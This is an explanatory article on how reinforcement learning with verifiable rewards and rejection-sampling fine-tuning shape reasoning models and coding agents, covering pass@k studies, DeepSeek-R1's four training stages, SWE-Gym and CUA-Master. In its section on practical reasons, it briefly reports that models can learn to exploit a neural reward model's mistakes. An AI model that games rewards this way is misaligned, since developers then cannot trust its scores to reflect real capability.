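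These observations could both be true. A model that has seen a lot of school mathematics before RLVR has little left to discover there, whereas an unfamiliar kind of logic puzzle may need only a procedure that the model can learn from easier examples. But failure at a fixed number of attempts before training shows only that the starting pass rate was low, so later success could reflect either a new skill or a large increase in how often the model uses a very rare one.

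#### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine RLVR with outside help. Each of three rounds runs as follows:

1. Sample up to 256 responses per training problem and record when the first correct one appears.
2. Choose 20 problems, ten that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it does not solve in 256.
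3. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those problems.
4. Run GRPO on a range of problems suited to the model's current level, with enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

Across five models, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts. Judging from the totals, they failed only 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

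These results do not show what RLVR can do alone. Using the teacher's solutions is distillation, even at only 20 per round, and the comparison includes no model that got the curriculum without those solutions, or the solutions without GRPO.

Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had a pass@1 of 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH500, although Wen and colleagues found it capable enough to judge difficult mathematical reasoning. It may have run out of tokens or written its answers in a form the verifier did not accept. If so, part of the improvement in coverage comes from finishing answers and formatting them correctly. The gain is more convincing for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2024 and from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, or by four and three problems on these 30-problem exams.

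### Sharpening without any training

If RLVR only sharpens the base model, one should be able to get the same improvement without changing a single parameter. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sample from the base model as if every complete response had its probability raised to a power α above 1 and then rescaled:

π_α(y | x) = π(y | x)^α / Z.

Sharpening the distribution over whole responses differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately without regard to what follows. Suppose a model starts a solution with A 40% of the time and with B 60% of the time, and that A has one possible continuation while B has ten equally likely ones. Squaring the first token's probabilities and renormalizing raises B's share to 69%. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole responses raises A's share to 82%, because the single response starting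 with A has probability 0.4, while each of the ten starting with B has probability 0.06.

Nobody can compute Z, because it sums over every possible response. Karan and Du therefore start from an ordinary response, repeatedly rewrite part of it, and accept or reject each rewrite according to the probability the base model assigns to the resulting response. They use no verifier or training data. According to Bangera and Gupta's summary in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), this method performed about as well as RLVR. Karan and Du also report that their samples stayed more varied than those of RLVR models.

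This result is the most direct support for the view that pass@1 gains need no new abilities. The sampler cannot add knowledge to the base model, so the base model could already solve any problem the sampler solves. The result also shows that a base model's likelihoods carry information about correctness, since the method fails whenever the likeliest responses are wrong. However, two methods can reach similar scores by solving different problems. The result therefore shows that sharpening is enough to produce gains of this size, but not whether RLVR produces its gains that way or could go further.

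#### Looking inside the model

Bangera and Gupta looked for changes in the internal activations of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with published checkpoints, across 13 stages of RLVR. At each stage, they planted arithmetic errors in correct GSM8K solutions and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the errors from the activations. If RLVR made the model better at recognizing errors, the probe should have become more accurate.

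The probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random faulty example above a random sound one (0.5 is chance), showed no clear trend during training. It stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 for one type of error and was equally flat for the others. The same kind of probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but only at about chance level during the reasoning steps. Training had therefore changed something about how the model gives its answer.

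The finding is consistent with sharpening but is a narrow test of it. Detecting planted arithmetic errors is only a small part of reasoning, and the first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RLVR, so the test would miss any earlier change. The model's pass@1 also rose only slightly over the period tested, from 58.0% to 61.3%.

The model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of the 128 tested. Bangera and Gupta say this proves the model already had the knowledge. A rise in coverage during training can't prove that, and if anything it is slight evidence against it. High coverage at the first checkpoint would be better evidence, but that checkpoint came after RLVR had begun.

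### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

There is strong evidence that RLVR raises pass@1 across many models, algorithms and tasks, often by more than ten points. How much of that gain comes from better reasoning is less certain. When Suqin Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, rather than only in the usual place, the base model's score rose on every benchmark. They attribute part of the gain from short RLVR runs to clearer presentation of answers.

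The evidence that coverage falls is fairly strong but limited to the usual recipe of a modest set of problems, few samples per problem and many updates. Yue and colleagues found the fall in several model families and in programming, and later experiments reproduced it on difficult mathematics benchmarks. In Cai and colleagues' ordinary RLVR run, LLaMA 3.1 8B's pass@256 on MATH500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. But the size of the fall varies widely with the benchmark and length of training, and several changes to the objective avoid it.

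The evidence that RLVR can't teach a model anything new is weak. No experiment with a finite number of attempts could establish this, and the finding that models solve almost no new problems after short training on familiar mathematics supports only a much narrower claim. The evidence that RLVR does teach something new is also thin, because many of the reported gains depend on one or two correct samples, a teacher's solutions or an unusually low starting score. Ordinary RLVR probably adds few problems to those a small model can solve, and most of its benefit probably comes from making the model solve problems more reliably.

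### Do the results apply to the largest systems?

The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters, and most training runs used between 2,000 and 17,000 problems. None of the experiments tests a leading system of 2026. The same mechanisms may apply to those systems, since any policy-gradient method will learn little from groups without a correct answer. Overtraining might do less damage if a developer has so many problems that the model rarely trains on the same one twice.

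The choice of base model is also less clear for large systems. DeepSeek-R1's developers, for example, fine-tuned a model on examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning. Comparing a finished system with the model just before its last stage of RLVR treats everything learned in earlier stages as already known, while comparing it with the original pre-trained model mixes the effects of RLVR with those of fine-tuning on examples.

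The difference between reliability and new ability also shrinks as tasks get longer. Suppose a coding task needs 100 consecutive steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. It completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is 0.7%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model completes the task on the first attempt 37% of the time. Training has only made the model more consistent at steps it could already do, but on a benchmark of whole tasks this would look like a new ability, because the base model would almost always fail all 256 attempts.

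## Where is the method used in building reasoning models and coding agents?

Developers who publish their training pipelines often use rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning one after the other. Fine-tuning on filtered solutions can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. It can also transfer what a model has learned from reinforcement learning to a fresh copy of the base model, or combine the skills of several models in one.

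### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

GRPO gets no signal from a problem unless at least one response in the group is correct. In groups of 16, this happens 1.6% of the time at a pass rate of 0.001 and 81% of the time at 0.1. A short round of fine-tuning that raised the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.1 would therefore make about fifty times as many groups useful. Very low pass rates are likely when the model has to do something unfamiliar, such as calling a tool in an exact format over many turns.

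Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, used the method in this way. They trained Qwen3-4B to judge solutions to mathematics problems, with Python available for checking calculations:

1. They sampled eight solutions to each problem and dropped problems with eight right or eight wrong solutions.
2. A language model examined the remaining solutions in one of two roles. The "forward" role follows the argument from the premises to the conclusion, and the "backward" role works from the answer back to the conditions of the problem.
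3. A filter kept an examination only if its verdict matched the known correctness of the solution.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 15,000 of these examinations, then trained it with GRPO on 50,000 more samples.

The resulting model can perform both roles. When it picked the best of 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, 79.0% of its choices were correct, compared with 72.4% for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. The filter in step 3 is weak, though, because a judge guessing at random between the two possible verdicts would pass half the time.

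A strong base model may not need this preparation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers think this worked because the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and written reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

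### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

The model trained by GRPO alone, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned well but was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore used it as a source of data for a second model, DeepSeek-R1. The company released R1 in January 2025, and a version of the report appeared in Nature as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The training had four stages:

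1. Cold start. DeepSeek gathered thousands of prompts and sampled several responses to each from R1-Zero at temperature 1.0. It kept responses with a correct answer and a readable format. An algebra program compared mathematical expressions, and simple rules caught repetition and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model, then tidied up the text. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the results.
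2. First reinforcement learning. GRPO trained this model with 16 responses per question and an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. Rejection sampling. DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt from the stage 2 model and kept only correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning samples. It added about 200,000 others, on subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the combined set for two to three passes.
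4. Second reinforcement learning. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and covered general requests as well as reasoning problems.

The next table gives the scores after each stage. LiveCodeBench and Aider-Polyglot test programming, SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold start | First RL | Rejection sampling | Second RL |
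|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 94.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The cold start raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% with only a few thousand examples. The resulting model still scored well below R1-Zero, which had supplied the examples, and DeepSeek attributes the gap to the small dataset.

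Stage 3 restarted from V3-Base, discarding the parameter changes from stage 2. The new model could therefore benefit from the earlier reinforcement learning only by imitating filtered samples. It still matched the stage 2 model in mathematics and competitive programming. Reinforcement learning had already improved the model that generated the samples, so this result does not show that filtering could have replaced reinforcement learning.

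The same stage merged a reasoning specialist with a general model. The added data included answers from DeepSeek-V3's training set and software-engineering examples. DeepSeek credits these additions for the gains on AlpacaEval and Aider-Polyglot.

#### The filters and the data

In the first reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek used only reasoning problems that a program could grade. For stage 3, it added problems whose answers are harder to grade this way, and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge responses to them against a reference answer. It also filtered out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

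The final set had 804,745 samples, including about 395,000 for mathematics and 211,000 for code. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU hours, a total that excludes pre-training V3-Base. DeepSeek does not report how many responses it sampled per prompt or how many it rejected.

The original tests for the programming problems in the cold-start data were not public, so DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that caught known incorrect solutions. This reduces the risk that a faulty program will pass.

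### Filtering a coding agent's work

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project through a terminal and a file editor. Its output is a trajectory, an alternating record of actions, such as commands and edits, and observations, such as the contents of a file or an error message. Filtering works much as it does in mathematics:

1. The agent receives a description of a fault and a copy of the project in an isolated environment.
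2. It reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or reaches a limit.
3. A program runs the project's tests on the changed code.
4. If the tests pass, the whole trajectory enters the training set.

The model did not write the observations, so training usually should not teach it to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues leave them out of the loss. For a trajectory of segments τ₁, τ₂ and so on, they minimise

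L = − Σ m_i · log π_θ(τ_i | all earlier segments),

where m_i is 0 for an observation and 1 for reasoning or an action. The model still reads every observation as context.

Suppose an agent writes 60 tokens to reason about a fault and open a file of 2,000 tokens. It then writes a 150-token edit and a 10-token test command, and the tests print 400 tokens. With tool output masked, the loss covers only the 220 tokens the agent wrote, out of 2,620. Without the mask, the model would train mostly on predicting file contents and test logs. Zhang and colleagues also mask tool output during GRPO, to reduce the risk that the model memorises it.

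The mask does not separate good actions from bad ones. If an agent makes a useless edit, undoes it and then fixes the fault, the tests pass and the model learns to imitate the useless edit too.

#### SWE-Gym

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built one of the first training environments of this kind, with 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. Each task has an average of 10 tests that the original code fails and a correct repair should pass. Setting up the environments took about 200 hours of human work.

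Their main dataset came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models produced 6,048 trajectories, and 491 passed the tests. A successful trajectory had about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the 491 successes and tested them on two benchmarks of real software faults:

| Model | SWE-bench Lite, before | After | SWE-bench Verified, before | After |
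|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.0% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| 14B | 2.7% | 12.7% | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| 32B | 3.0% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.6% |

These gains come from distillation, although Pan and colleagues call the method rejection sampling fine-tuning. *SWE-smith* (2025) also uses the term in this wider sense, for training a student model on an expert model's successful attempts at the tasks.

Self-training worked less well. The fine-tuned 32B model tried each task six times and produced 868 successful attempts. Pan and colleagues trained the original 32B model on these and the 491 from the stronger models. Adding the model's own attempts lowered the score on SWE-bench Lite from 15.3% to 8.7%. They suggest that a policy-gradient method or a stronger base model might do better. An excess of easy tasks may also have contributed to the drop.

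A second experiment, which used a more restricted agent with a fixed workflow, produced many repeated successes on a few tasks. The 7B model made 30 attempts at each of 230 tasks, and its 172 successes came from only 36 tasks. Training on at most two successes per task gave a score of 9.7% on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 9.3% for the full set, a difference of one problem in 300. Over two rounds of self-training, the 7B model improved from 7.0% to 9.0% and then to 10.0%. The 32B model improved from 19.0% to 19.7% in the first round and did not improve in the second.

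Self-training can improve a model more when the model starts with an obvious fault, such as the badly formatted commands described in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*.

### CUA-Master

Later pipelines collect far more data and add reinforcement learning at the end. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3.5-27B to operate a computer with a mouse, a keyboard and shell commands. Each practice task has a virtual machine and a program that checks whether the agent achieved the goal.

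One round of their procedure runs as follows:

1. A strong "annotator" model extracts tasks and actions from tutorial videos. It splits them into basic operations and combines these into new tasks, each with its own checking program.
2. The agent attempts the new tasks. After a failure, the annotator finds the step where the attempt went wrong. The system restores the machine to an earlier state, and the agent tries again from there with a description of the problem.
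3. The successful and most efficient branch enters the training set.
4. Fine-tuning starts from the original checkpoint and uses all the data collected so far.
5. Yu and colleagues analyse the new model's failures and collect more data where it is weak.

The three rounds added 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks. A variant of GRPO then trained the model on about 12,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each.

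Restarting from the same checkpoint is meant to keep the model from drifting over successive rounds, as in ReST-EM. Yu and colleagues took the practice from earlier work on computer-use agents, including Qwen-CUA and EvoCUA. Training takes more compute each round because the set of tasks grows, reaching all 115,000 in the last round.

Retrying from the point of failure keeps more hard tasks in the training set. On tasks that combine 40 operations across three applications, it succeeded 49.8% of the time, compared with 14.6% for restarting from the beginning the same number of times. Like a hint in STaR, the annotator's feedback helps the agent succeed where it would otherwise fail, but the feedback does not give away the solution. Removing the failed branch also keeps many mistakes out of the training data.

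| Benchmark | Qwen-3.5-27B | After all stages |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld Verified | 54.6 | 80.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 0.8 | 36.9 |
| WeaveBench | 13.5 | 43.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1.3 | 25.0 |

Reinforcement learning contributed about 15 points each on OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam, the two hardest benchmarks, so the fine-tuning rounds account for roughly 21 and 9 points, respectively. The starting score on OSWorld 2.0 was 0.8, so GRPO alone would probably have had few successes to reward.

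Yu and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning because the gains from fine-tuning were levelling off. They do not report a fourth round of fine-tuning on the same 12,000 tasks, so it is unclear how much of the last gain came from the change of method.

The model in training improved much less when it served as its own annotator than when a stronger model did, so this is not pure self-training either. The annotator also checked the actions reconstructed from videos before they entered the training set, but no one ran them on a real machine.

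### Practical reasons for using it

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning lets developers sample and train at different times and on different machines, while reinforcement learning has to alternate between the two. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning system has separate modules for generating responses, computing model-based rewards, checking answers and updating the model. After most of these steps, it moves models out of GPU memory to make room for the next step.

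DeepSeek's researchers made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluation took too long, and they proposed rejection sampling as one solution for later versions. If attempts are sampled before training, a slow or broken test environment only delays the dataset. Pan and colleagues lost some attempts in one batch to infrastructure errors, which at most left them with fewer successes.

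Developers can also inspect a dataset before training a model on it. DeepSeek could remove unreadable reasoning with a filter, but it had to add a reward during reinforcement learning to discourage the model from mixing languages. That reward slightly lowered performance in a test on a 7B model.

A filter can use graders that would be risky in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reinforcement learning on reasoning problems because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes. For the same reason, it limited preference rewards to 400 steps in the last stage of training. It did use DeepSeek-V3 as a judge when filtering samples for stage 3. A judge's mistakes can still enter the filtered dataset, but the model that generates the samples does not keep adapting to them as it would in reinforcement learning.

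Developers can use the same data to train several models. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on its 800,000 samples. Pan and colleagues reused most of their successful trajectories, with an equal number of failures, to train a model that scores attempts. Using this scorer to choose the best of 16 attempts raised the 32B agent's result on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% to 32.0%.

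Training on a fixed dataset with the ordinary supervised loss is also easier to keep stable. DeepSeek reports that GRPO performed worse when the clipping limit was too low and could become unstable when it was too high. However, a stable loss does not guarantee a better model, as the fall from 15.3% to 8.7% in Pan and colleagues' experiment shows.

### What closed laboratories do not disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable accounts of how they train their leading models. Outsiders do not know how many samples these companies draw per problem, how they filter those samples, whether they restart from an earlier checkpoint, or how much each training stage improves the model. Outsiders also cannot infer these details from the finished models' benchmark scores, because different pipelines could produce the same score.
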